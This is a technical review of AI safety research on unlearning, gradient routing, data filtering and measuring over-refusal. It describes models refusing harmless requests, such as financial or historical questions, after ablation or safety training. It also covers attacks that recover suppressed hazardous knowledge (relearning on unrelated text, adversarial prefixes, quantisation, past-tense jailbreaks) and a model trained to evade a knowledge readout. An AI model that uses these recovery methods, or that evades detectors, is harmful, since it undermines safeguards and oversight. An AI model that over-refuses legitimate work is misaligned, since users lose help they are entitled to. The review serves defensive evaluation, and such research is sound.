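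### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

An attacker with the weights may well have some of the hazardous material too, so a test that retrains only on harmless text can underestimate what the attacker could recover. Deeb and Roger found a way to retrain on real forget-set facts without teaching the model the test answers. They collected unrelated facts, such as the years of different historical events, and had the model unlearn all of them. They then split the facts into two groups, T and V, retrained the model on T and tested it on V. The facts in T give no clues to those in V, so a high score on V must come from information that unlearning left in the weights.

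They split each dataset into five groups of 157 questions, using four for retraining and one for testing. They tried six learning rates, kept the best result, and repeated the test with a second choice of V. Their main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the facts included historical dates, exam questions and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. They measured

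recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining)

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% for every unlearning method tested, including RMU, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovers, because guessing alone scores 25%. Suppose the original model scores 65% after retraining and the unlearned model scores 57%. The recovery rate is 88%, but subtracting 25 points from both scores shows that the attack recovered 32 of 40 points, or 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

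Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the historical dates. Ablation may likewise damage a model badly without removing the dangerous knowledge.

They also tested whether the method gives false alarms. They invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy on the held-out people was 31.2%, close to chance, so the retraining data revealed little about them. To check that the test could find hidden knowledge, they taught a model some of these birth years with the later half of its layers frozen. Then they froze the earlier half and ran unlearning on the later half. The facts were still in the earlier layers, but accuracy on them fell to 35%. Retraining on some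 of the birth years raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

One result with invented facts favoured unlearning. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, little better than guessing, but RMU did not. Facts learned in fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, so success on invented facts may not carry over to the knowledge that matters for safety.

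Some defences aim to make fine-tuning fail. Deeb and Roger tested one, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text. After a longer search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered about as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A developer who reports that retraining failed should therefore say how many settings the evaluators tried.

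Failure to recover the facts in V does not prove that they were removed. If the model stored each fact in a different place, retraining might restore access to the facts in T but not to those in V. The test also requires separate facts, so it does not work for a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with the rest. Writing harmful answers is largely such a skill. A version for ablation could test the factual part by retraining the ablated model to answer questions about some hazardous substances and then asking it about others.

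### Indirect questions

A model that fails direct questions may still use the fact in a longer chain of reasoning. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they ask on which continent he held citizenship. To answer "Europe", the model has to use the missing fact without stating it. They wrote questions with six logical structures and measured forgetting as

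1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning)

For NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, forgetting was 71.9% on direct questions but 26.8% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence, so testing only direct questions would have greatly overstated how well the method worked. For RMU on the same model, forgetting was lower on direct questions (22.0%) than on questions that combine several conditions (87.9%). A high forgetting score on complicated questions may also mean that the model reasons less well, so an evaluator should include equally complicated questions about facts the model was meant to keep.

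*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tests whether a model that has unlearned a target fact has also lost the facts from which the target could be deduced. It applied four unlearning methods to four models, using 55 target facts. No method reached 0.8 on both removing those supporting facts and keeping everything else.

Qian and colleagues also measured how easily unlearned answers return, using three methods that do not retrain the model, and found existing unlearning methods vulnerable. The first samples many answers instead of taking the most likely one, the second repeats key words from the question, and the third is quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory. Quantisation can reverse unlearning because unlearning often changes weights by less than a rounding step, so the original and unlearned weights round to the same numbers. Ablation should be less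 exposed to quantisation, since a weight of zero normally stays zero after rounding. But it is as exposed as any other method to sampling and repeated key words, and testing those takes much less compute than fine-tuning.

### Reading the answer inside the model

Researchers can also look for surviving knowledge in a model's activations. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a police technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The method gives the model a multiple-choice question and records the activation x at the last word of each option. Over a set of questions that the model is known to answer correctly, it computes the average difference

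w = average of (x for the correct option − mean x for the wrong options)

For a new question, the method scores each option by the dot product of x with w and takes the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises. On questions the models did not know, the method was right 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The test worked well on models with hidden knowledge. It recovered 93% of the concealed answers from a version of Gemma-2-9B that answers properly only after a password, and 90% from a version with circuit breaking, a defence that trains the model to disrupt its own harmful answers. After RMU, however, recognition in Gemma-2-9B fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers the model had never learned. In an RMU version of Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 85% to 36%. Dingeto calls the condition of the first two models concealment and that of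 the RMU models erasure.

The positive results are convincing, and they suggest a quick check on an ablation. If the ablated model still recognises the correct answers to hazardous questions, it has kept the knowledge, and no relearning test is needed to show that. The negative results are much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Łucki and colleagues had already tried to read answers from the layers of the RMU version of Zephyr and got 31.8% at best, but retraining the same model on ten harmless texts raised its score to 61.6%. RMU scrambles the activations that a readout depends on, so a readout is likely to find nothing whether or not the facts survive elsewhere in the weights.

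Dingeto concedes that light fine-tuning can bring some unlearned knowledge back, and that the readout cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. Dingeto also trained a model to evade the readout, and the model succeeded.

### What should count as unlearning

Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the weights stay fixed. RMU seems to fail this test, even though the test ignores later fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues found a single block of text that, placed before the questions, raised the accuracy of the RMU version of Zephyr from 29.9% to 53.9% with no change to its weights. Earlier attempts with the standard GCG attack had failed, partly because its search works poorly when activations are noisy. When no known prompt recovers the knowledge, the reason is often that nobody has yet searched in the right way.

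The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) set a stricter standard, under which unlearning should ideally withstand attempts to extract the knowledge, unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, and small amounts of fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues are also stricter, counting unlearning as a failure if any method recovers substantial accuracy, either with the weights fixed or after training on data that has almost nothing to do with the missing knowledge. The limit on training data excludes the unfair attack of simply teaching the model the material again. RMU clearly fails this test.

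Deeb and Roger give a formal version. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. If the true answer had been 1949, the final weights should be the same, apart from the randomness of training. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require this much, because it may be enough to make the knowledge hard to reach. They prefer the stricter target because evaluators have repeatedly overestimated how hard the knowledge was to reach.

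Yoon and colleagues reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a model retrained without specified data, so even a perfect score on these tests would not be enough to meet their definition. They class WMDP as a measure of capability suppression because it lists subjects to suppress, not documents to delete. They also point to derived capabilities, which are skills that a model builds from its training data and can apply to new problems. If a developer has to remove some unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics, the model may lose the ability to reproduce them but still solve other hard problems because it once trained on them. Questions about the deleted solutions would not detect this. The equivalent for harmful capability would be a model that has lost every listed recipe but can still work out a new one.

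At the other extreme, in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) use "unlearning" for a method that doesn't change the weights. Their system compares each prompt with a library of forbidden topics and, when it finds a match, rotates the model's activations away from that topic. They say that the content stays in the weights and that they intend the method for closed models. On one small set of invented facts, a statistical test could not distinguish the modified model's answers from those of a model that was never trained on them. That may be all that matters when users can only send prompts, but anyone with the weights could leave the rotation out.

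Much of the disagreement is therefore about which attacker to defend against. A developer can avoid it by naming the attacker and the test instead of saying that a capability was "removed". Orgad and colleagues similarly state that they are not trying to erase knowledge, and claim only to have impaired the model's ability to generate harmful answers. The return of that ability after retraining on 30 examples does not contradict their claim.

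## Training a model so that deleting a component deletes a capability

Ordinary training stores knowledge wherever doing so lowers the loss, so anyone who ablates a model afterwards first has to find the right weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) cite pruned models that quickly relearned a deleted concept, and suggest this may be because the right part of a network is hard to identify after training. In their method, the developer instead reserves some parameters before training, confines the unwanted knowledge to them, and deletes them at the end.

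### Choosing which weights learn from which text

After each batch of text, training normally changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing adds a mask m that depends on the text x. In its simplest form, the update is

θ ← θ − η · m(x) · ∂L/∂θ

where η is the learning rate. A weight learns from x as usual if its mask is 1, and stays the same if its mask is 0.

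Cloud and colleagues put their masks on the gradients that flow backwards through the activations of a few layers. This also changes the gradients that other weights receive, and it lets some of the unwanted text update weights outside the reserved part. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore mask the gradients of the weights themselves, as in the formula, and call their version selective gradient masking. In their largest model, the reserved block consists of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden MLP units in each layer. If biology is the subject to remove, the training rules are:

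| Text | Blocks that make the prediction | Blocks that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Both | Reserved block only |
| Labelled as something else | General block only | General block only |
| Unlabelled | Both | Both |

The second rule trains the general block to work without the reserved one. After training, the developer sets every weight in the reserved block to zero.

A toy model shows why the rules work. The general block has one weight, g, for a biology fact, and the reserved block has another, r, for the same fact. Both start at 0. The model's output is g + r, the correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − g − r)². With a learning rate of 0.5, each training step adds half the remaining error to every weight that is free to change.

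In ordinary training, the first biology text moves both weights to 0.5. The output is now correct, but deleting the reserved block would only halve it. With masking, the reserved weight r reaches about 0.94 after four biology texts while the general weight g stays at 0, so deletion returns the output to 0. A fact about cookery has its own pair of weights. The reserved block is off during cookery texts, so only the general weight changes, and deletion doesn't affect it.

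Suppose a fifth text repeats the biology fact, but nobody has labelled it. Training on it can change both weights, but the remaining error is only about 0.06, so g rises by about 0.03. If the developer had instead filtered out the four labelled texts and missed the fifth, the error would still have been 1, and g would have risen to 0.5.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved block can predict something, the general block learns little about it from unlabelled text on the same subject. But in the toy model, g rises to 0.5 despite the masking if the unlabelled text contains a fact that the reserved block can't predict at all. Real networks do somewhat better, because related facts share features. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream of a 303-million-parameter model, words such as "Oregon", "Texas"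 and "Sacramento" became associated with that number too.

### The first language-model tests

Cloud and colleagues first tried to remove a topic from a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The topic covered all stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up 20% of the data. When some of these stories were unlabelled, routing removed more of the topic than filtering out the labelled ones, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. Filtering withstood retraining best when all the forest stories were labelled. In that case, routing did about as well as RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, once Cloud and colleagues had corrected for the general damage from routing. That damage grew with the amount of data they routed.

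They also routed 20 virology-related tokens in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the reserved block raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially damaged the model in general. They repaired it with 32 training steps on web text, then retrained it on two of the hazardous texts. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. The larger remaining increase on hazardous biology is evidence of targeted removal, but it is much smaller than the initial increase.

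### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labelled 3.7% of the text as biology. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They also applied RMU to a model trained on all the text.

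Each loss was converted into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model reaches the same loss with 38% less training compute than its full run. A negative penalty means the model does better than the ordinary one. The last column shows how many steps of fine-tuning on a mixture of biology and other text restored the ordinary model's performance on biology.

| Method | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general subjects | Steps to relearn biology |
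|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Not reported | Not reported | 50 |
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 38% | 5% | 350 |

On biology itself, the penalty was 99% for masking and 95% to 96% for the filters. Relearning after masking took 92 million tokens of biology text, roughly two-thirds of the amount in the original training data. Masking resisted relearning for about as long as filtering did, so it counts as removal. For RMU, the ratio of relearning effort to learning effort was only about 0.15.

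A model that is worse in general might also relearn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models that they had stopped training early, when their general performance matched the masked model's. The masked model still took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one. However, its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

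The table also shows that masking has a 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment, subjects that a developer would want to keep. The strict filter does more harm there because it discards those articles entirely. On general subjects, both filtered models outperform the ordinary model because they are trained with the same compute on the remaining text, while the masked model falls slightly behind.

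Keeping the reserved block for trusted users doesn't avoid the performance loss either. Before deletion, the masked model's penalty on biology was already 85%, because only a small part of the network had been free to learn from the labelled articles. A looser version, with a larger reserved block and fewer masked gradients, reduced that penalty to 30%. Deleting its reserved block raised the penalty to 88%, so the removal was somewhat less thorough than filtering.

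### When labels are missing

Labeling the data is the main practical difficulty for both filtering and masking, because a developer needs the labels before an expensive training run begins. Shilov and colleagues note that one classifier for hazardous biology catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant.

They measured the effect of missed documents by training models on English and Spanish children's stories and trying to remove the Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the general block. With filtering, all of it would count as leaked. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

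These conditions are favourable because Spanish has many words that English lacks, and Shilov and colleagues chose the unlabelled stories at random. A real classifier instead makes systematic mistakes. If it consistently misses laboratory protocols, for example, the reserved block may learn textbook virology while the general block learns the protocols.

### Filtering at a larger scale

The best evidence on filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), for which the team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They built a list of terms related to biological threats and removed any document containing at least two of them. This strong filter discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A weaker version used a classifier in the final stage to keep some harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less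 than 1% of the total compute, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology, over ten times what defences applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the defence that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text.

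The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect masked models to have the same weakness. However, an attacker who can already find the right passage may get little extra help from the model.

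### Several removable modules in one model

A model trained on filtered data has one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants one version with virology and another without it has to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) uses gradient routing to get both versions from one training run. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) add a small module to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module and sometimes also updates the general weights. Each module can be kept or deleted, so four modules allow 16 combinations.

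They report a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training after which it performs as well as the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means the tested model performs as well as the fully trained ordinary model. The table gives results for 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories, with four of 48 topics in separate modules. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on a topic as uncertain as possible.

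| Method | General topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model that never trained on a topic still reaches 0.78, because it learns much of what it needs from other stories. GRAM should therefore be compared with the filtered models, and it matches them closely. MaxEnt looks only slightly worse at first, but fine-tuning restores almost all of the removed capability.

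Roland and colleagues found the same pattern in 800-million-parameter models trained on web text, code and papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Their fine-tuning attack used about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1.3% of the original training text on that subject, so an attacker with more data could recover more capability. When they removed half the labels, GRAM held the ratio on deleted subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. They list non-random label errors as an open question.

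When labels were complete, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. It trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and then adds a separate, removable set of LoRA weights for each sensitive subject. GRAM did better when labels were missing or when several modules were on at once.

Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting the modules put larger models further behind ordinary models of the same size on the deleted subjects. But the larger models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones, and an attacker cares about absolute ability.

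In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divide knowledge much more finely. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own combination of 100 neurons from a shared pool. Switching off one article's neurons removed the facts found only in that article, much as retraining without it did, but kept facts that also appeared in other articles. This suits a copyright request, but hazardous knowledge would survive if it appeared in several sources.

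### What the tests leave open

The studies of masking and GRAM measured how well models predict text and did not test whether a model could write a harmful answer. Shilov and colleagues say their models are too small for meaningful results on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation between modules. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied routing after pretraining, in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but its aim was to remove a habit of cheating on tasks rather than knowledge.

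Some dangerous abilities may also depend so heavily on general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, acknowledges this problem. According to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and may never do so. Filtering is closer to practical use. O'Brien and colleagues list several frontier developers that mention filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none of these developers gives precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result.

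## Measuring refusals of harmless requests

Several of the ablations described so far made models refuse more often, and the extra refusals usually affect some harmless requests too. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, especially ones that resemble harmful requests.

### Why ablation can add refusals

When a model starts to answer, compliant and refusing openings compete for probability, so weakening the components that support compliance makes refusal more likely, even if the ablation leaves the components that produce refusals intact. Orgad and colleagues found that their pruned models became more cautious, and concluded that some of the pruned weights normally suppress refusals.

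A simple model shows which requests this affects most. Let Δ measure how strongly the model favours complying over refusing, so that

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

Suppose an ablation lowers Δ by 1 on every request. The chance of refusing a plainly harmless question with Δ = 6 rises from 0.2% to 0.7%, a change few tests would detect. The chance of refusing a borderline question with Δ = 1 rises from 27% to 50%. Most questions in ordinary benchmarks are plainly harmless, so these benchmarks can miss a large increase in over-refusal.

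Training can add refusals more directly. In ASGUARD, Park and colleagues first trained scaling factors for attention heads, then fine-tuned the whole model with the scaling in place, and finally removed the scaling. The loss in both training stages rewards refusals and has no term for answering harmless requests. Park and colleagues think the scaled heads carry information to later layers about whether a question is historical. If so, suppressing them could lead the model to refuse real historical questions, such as how chemists discovered nitroglycerine.

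### Harmless prompts that look harmful

*XSTest* (2023) introduced 250 hand-written safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?". Several leading models of the time refused many of them. The paper attributes this to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts more to particular words than to what the user is asking. One of two Llama 2 variants dismissed questions about how to blow up a balloon or smash a ball as "not meaningful".

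By 2024, newer models could answer nearly all of these prompts. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore built a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write toxic requests in ten categories and turn each into five harmless requests that other models might still refuse. Three other language models then voted on whether each result was safe. One prompt that passed was a request for legitimate ways to protect assets from being discovered.

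OR-Bench has three sets of prompts. OR-Bench-80K contains 80,000 harmless prompts. OR-Bench-Hard-1K contains about 1,000 of these, each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models. OR-Bench-Toxic contains about 600 harmful prompts, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything.

Cui and colleagues built the hard set from prompts that models had refused, so refusal rates on it don't describe everyday use. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard set but only 9.0% of the full set of 80,000 prompts. The hard set may also contain some harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the prompts that passed the vote were toxic, but models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts, so selecting for refusals would increase their share. The hard set is better for comparing a model before and after a change than for estimating how many users will encounter a refusal.

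Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Defences against jailbreaks showed the same pattern. When Cui and colleagues added demonstrations to the prompt to discourage harmful answers, both models they tested refused more toxic prompts, and more harmless ones, than with any other defence. SmoothLLM, which perturbs the input several times and combines the results, slightly raised both refusal rates.

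A system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation, can greatly change refusal rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 62% of the toxic prompts and 12.7% of the hard harmless ones. An instruction to be both helpful and safe raised these rates to about 97% and 68%. A developer can add such an instruction in minutes, so it is a useful baseline for an ablation. If the ablation doesn't produce a better combination of rates than the instruction does, finding the components has been of little use.

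### What ASGUARD did to harmless requests

Park and colleagues say in their abstract that ASGUARD reduces attacks while "minimizing over refusal". They tested it on the hard and toxic sets from OR-Bench. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) and refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column is their own summary score, where higher is better.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Past-tense ASR | Toxic prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Overall score |
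|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 42% | 88.5% | 28.9% | – |
| Selected heads set to zero | 29% | 86.7% | 34.7% | 35.1 |
| Learned scaling only | 13% | 96.9% | 66.2% | 50.3 |
| ASGUARD, complete | 8% | 96.4% | 66.8% | 52.9 |
| Fine-tuning, 5% refusal examples | 21% | 94.1% | 50.8% | 46.7 |
| Fine-tuning, 30% refusal examples | 3% | 91.9% | 80.3% | 45.6 |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 38% | 90.2% | 33.2% | 36.7 |
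| Adding a refusal direction | 41% | 87.9% | 29.7% | 32.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 0% | 85.1% | 84.8% | 36.3 |
| Representation bending | 11% | 96.1% | 77.9% | 48.4 |

Setting the selected heads to zero lowered ASR by 13 points and raised refusals of harmless requests by about 6 points. The complete ASGUARD method lowered ASR by 34 points but raised refusals of harmless requests by 38 points, so the model refused two-thirds of the hard harmless prompts. If a service received 1,000 borderline requests like those in the two OR-Bench sets, 50 of them harmful, ASGUARD would refuse about 4 more harmful requests and about 360 more harmless ones at these rates. This estimate excludes past-tense attacks, where most of the benefit lies.

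Park and colleagues reply that rival methods do worse, and on Llama several do. Circuit breaking (2024) stopped every past-tense attack but refused 84.8% of the harmless prompts. Representation bending, a later method of the same family, had a higher ASR than ASGUARD and refused more harmless prompts. Adding a refusal direction to the model's activations (2023) changed very little.

"Minimizing" is still the wrong word for an increase from 28.9% to 66.8%. Every method in the table with fewer harmless refusals than ASGUARD also had a higher ASR, so the best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. Park and colleagues describe their result as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other method is better on one measure without being worse on another. On ASR and harmless refusals alone, this is true of ASGUARD, but also of the unmodified model.

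The comparison also differs across models. In Qwen2.5-7B, ASGUARD lowered ASR from 51% to 8% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 12.9% to 70.5%. Representation bending lowered ASR to 30% and slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests, to 12.2%, although the model also refused fewer toxic prompts (75.4%, down from 79.5%). A developer who needs the model to stay useful might well prefer representation bending. Circuit breaking hardly changed Qwen, so its result on Llama may reflect its training settings as much as the method.

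Park and colleagues drew both their training and test prompts from past-tense versions of the same benchmark of 100 harmful requests. The attack success rates may therefore make every method trained on those prompts look more effective than it is. The harmless prompts came from a different source, so the over-refusal figures don't have this problem.

Park and colleagues showed that the choice of heads mattered by applying the complete procedure to ten random heads outside the circuits they had found. ASR fell to 5%, slightly lower than with the selected heads, but the refusal rate on harmless requests rose to 89.0%. As in the control experiment of Kasliwal and colleagues, localisation mainly made the added refusals more selective. The control used only one random set, so it is unclear how much the result would vary with another.

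### How the overall score hides the cost

The overall score is the mean of two numbers:

overall = ½ × (fall in ASR, in percentage points + R)

R, which Park and colleagues call a robustness score, is itself the mean of three parts, expressed as a percentage:

- the rise in toxic refusals, divided by the largest rise possible
- one minus the rise in harmless refusals, divided by the largest rise possible
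- one minus the relative change in accuracy on the MMLU exam

For ASGUARD on Llama, the toxic part is (96.4 − 88.5)/(100 − 88.5), or about 0.69. The harmless part is 1 − (66.8 − 28.9)/(100 − 28.9), or about 0.47. Exam accuracy didn't change, so the last part is 1. Averaging the three parts and multiplying by 100 gives R = 71.8.

An unmodified model scores 0, 1 and 1 on these parts, so its R is 66.7. By this measure ASGUARD made Llama more robust, even though it more than doubled the refusals of harmless prompts. The unmodified model's overall score is 33.3. Zeroing the heads scored 35.1, only 1.8 points higher, and adding a refusal direction scored 32.8, which is 0.5 points lower.

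The formula also gives a high score to a useless model that refuses every request. Such a model would have an ASR of zero, and the three parts of its R would be 1, 0 and 1. It could keep its exam score because refusals don't affect the usual scoring by answer letter. Its R would again be 66.7, and its overall score on Llama would be (42 + 66.7)/2 = 54.3, higher than ASGUARD's 52.9. It would also score higher than ASGUARD on Gemma-2-9B (52.3 to 44.6) and OLMo-2-7B (47.3 to 46.3). On Qwen both score 58.8.

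This is partly because R divides each change by the largest possible increase. Llama already refused 88.5% of toxic prompts, so toxic refusals could rise by only 11.5 points, while harmless refusals could rise by 71.1. One point of toxic refusal therefore counts about six times as much as one point of harmless refusal.

This weighting also decided the ranking when Park and colleagues trained versions of Llama against the GCG suffix attack. Fine-tuning with 30% refusal examples lowered ASR from 15% to 2% and refusals of harmless prompts from 28.9% to 2.3%, but it also lowered refusals of toxic prompts from 88.5% to 66.1%. With ASGUARD, ASR fell to 1%, and the model refused 96.7% of toxic prompts and 59.5% of harmless ones. The overall score was 13.4 for fine-tuning and 45.0 for ASGUARD. Developers would disagree about that ranking, so they need to see the separate rates.

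### Caution and discrimination

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognising them, or because it has become readier to refuse anything suspicious. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two changes. It treats the model as if it gave each request a danger score and refused whenever the score passed a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises refusals of toxic and harmless prompts together. Discrimination is the distance between the average scores of the two groups:

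d′ = z(share of toxic prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For unmodified Llama, d′ is 1.20 − (−0.56), or about 1.76. For ASGUARD it is 1.799 − 0.434, or about 1.36.

If ASGUARD had only lowered the threshold and kept d′ at 1.76, refusing 96.4% of toxic prompts would have meant refusing about 52% of the harmless ones. The model actually refused 66.8%. On this calculation, about 23 points of the increase come from greater caution and about 15 from poorer discrimination. The same calculation for all four models gives:

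| Model | d′, unmodified | d′, heads set to zero | d′, complete ASGUARD | Harmless refusals, unmodified → complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 1.51 | 1.36 | 28.9% → 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.96 | 1.90 | 1.51 | 12.9% → 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.15 | 70.5% → 88.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.46 | 43.5% → 69.2% |

The calculation works only if the toxic score is a refusal rate, but Park and colleagues label it only "General Refusal". Figures from Cui and colleagues support reading it as a refusal rate. They found that Llama-3.1-8B accepted 9.0% of the toxic prompts and Gemma-2-9B accepted 2.0%, which implies refusal rates of 91.0% and 98.0%, close to the 88.5% and 96.7% that Park and colleagues give for the same models. Small differences are expected because Park and colleagues used a system prompt and Cui and colleagues did not.

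The fall on Llama is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 600 toxic and 1,000 harmless prompts, the difference of 0.39 has a standard error of about 0.13.

A more serious doubt is whether danger scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. Cui and colleagues picked the hard harmless prompts because they were close to the borderline, so those prompts' scores may well vary less than the toxic prompts' scores. If toxic scores were about 1.65 times as spread out, a lower threshold alone would explain ASGUARD's results on Llama, with no loss of discrimination. For the other models, a ratio of about 1.3 would be enough. Larger ratios than these would imply that discrimination improved. The safest conclusion is that ASGUARD made the models much more likely to refuse, and that these figures provide no good evidence that it made them better at telling toxic prompts from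 harmless ones.

An evaluator could settle the question by giving the unmodified model a series of increasingly cautious system prompts and plotting its refusal rate on toxic requests against its refusal rate on harmless ones. If the ablated model falls on the curve, a system prompt could have produced the same refusal rates. If it falls below the curve, it refuses fewer toxic requests for the same rate of harmless refusals, so the ablation has made it worse at telling toxic requests from harmless ones.

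Circuit breaking on Llama fails under any assumption about spread. Refusals of toxic prompts fell from 88.5% to 85.1% while refusals of harmless prompts rose to 84.8%, and a lower threshold cannot move the two rates in opposite directions. Its d′ is about 0.01, so whether a prompt was toxic had almost no effect on whether the model refused it. Setting the selected heads to zero also moved the rates in opposite directions, but the drop in refusals of toxic prompts was less than 2 points and could be due to chance.

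These d′ values cover only plainly worded toxic prompts, while ASGUARD was designed for past-tense attacks. Counting every failed attack as a refusal gives a rough d′ for those attacks. The refusal rate is then 58% before ASGUARD and 92% after, and d′, calculated against the refusal rate on harmless prompts, rises from about 0.76 to about 0.97. Zeroing the heads raises it to about 0.95, with far fewer refusals of harmless prompts than ASGUARD. With only 100 harmful requests, either increase could be due to chance.

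### Harmless financial questions

General benchmarks also missed much of the caution that pruning caused in the models of Orgad and colleagues. They suspected that the damage would be worst in subjects where models have learned to refuse some requests but should answer others. Finance is one, because a model should refuse to help with insider trading but explain how a pension works. They generated a set of harmless financial questions and sorted the answers from the intact and pruned models:

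| Model | Long answer | Apology | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% → 12.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.3% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.7% → 93.3% | 0.0% → 73.0% | 0.0% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% → 89.7% | 0.0% → 45.9% | 0.0% → 0.5% |

Pruned Llama became nearly useless for financial advice. Pruned Qwen2.5-14B usually apologised and then answered the question, so one response could count as both an apology and a long answer. Orgad and colleagues also noticed that answers were slightly less coherent after pruning.

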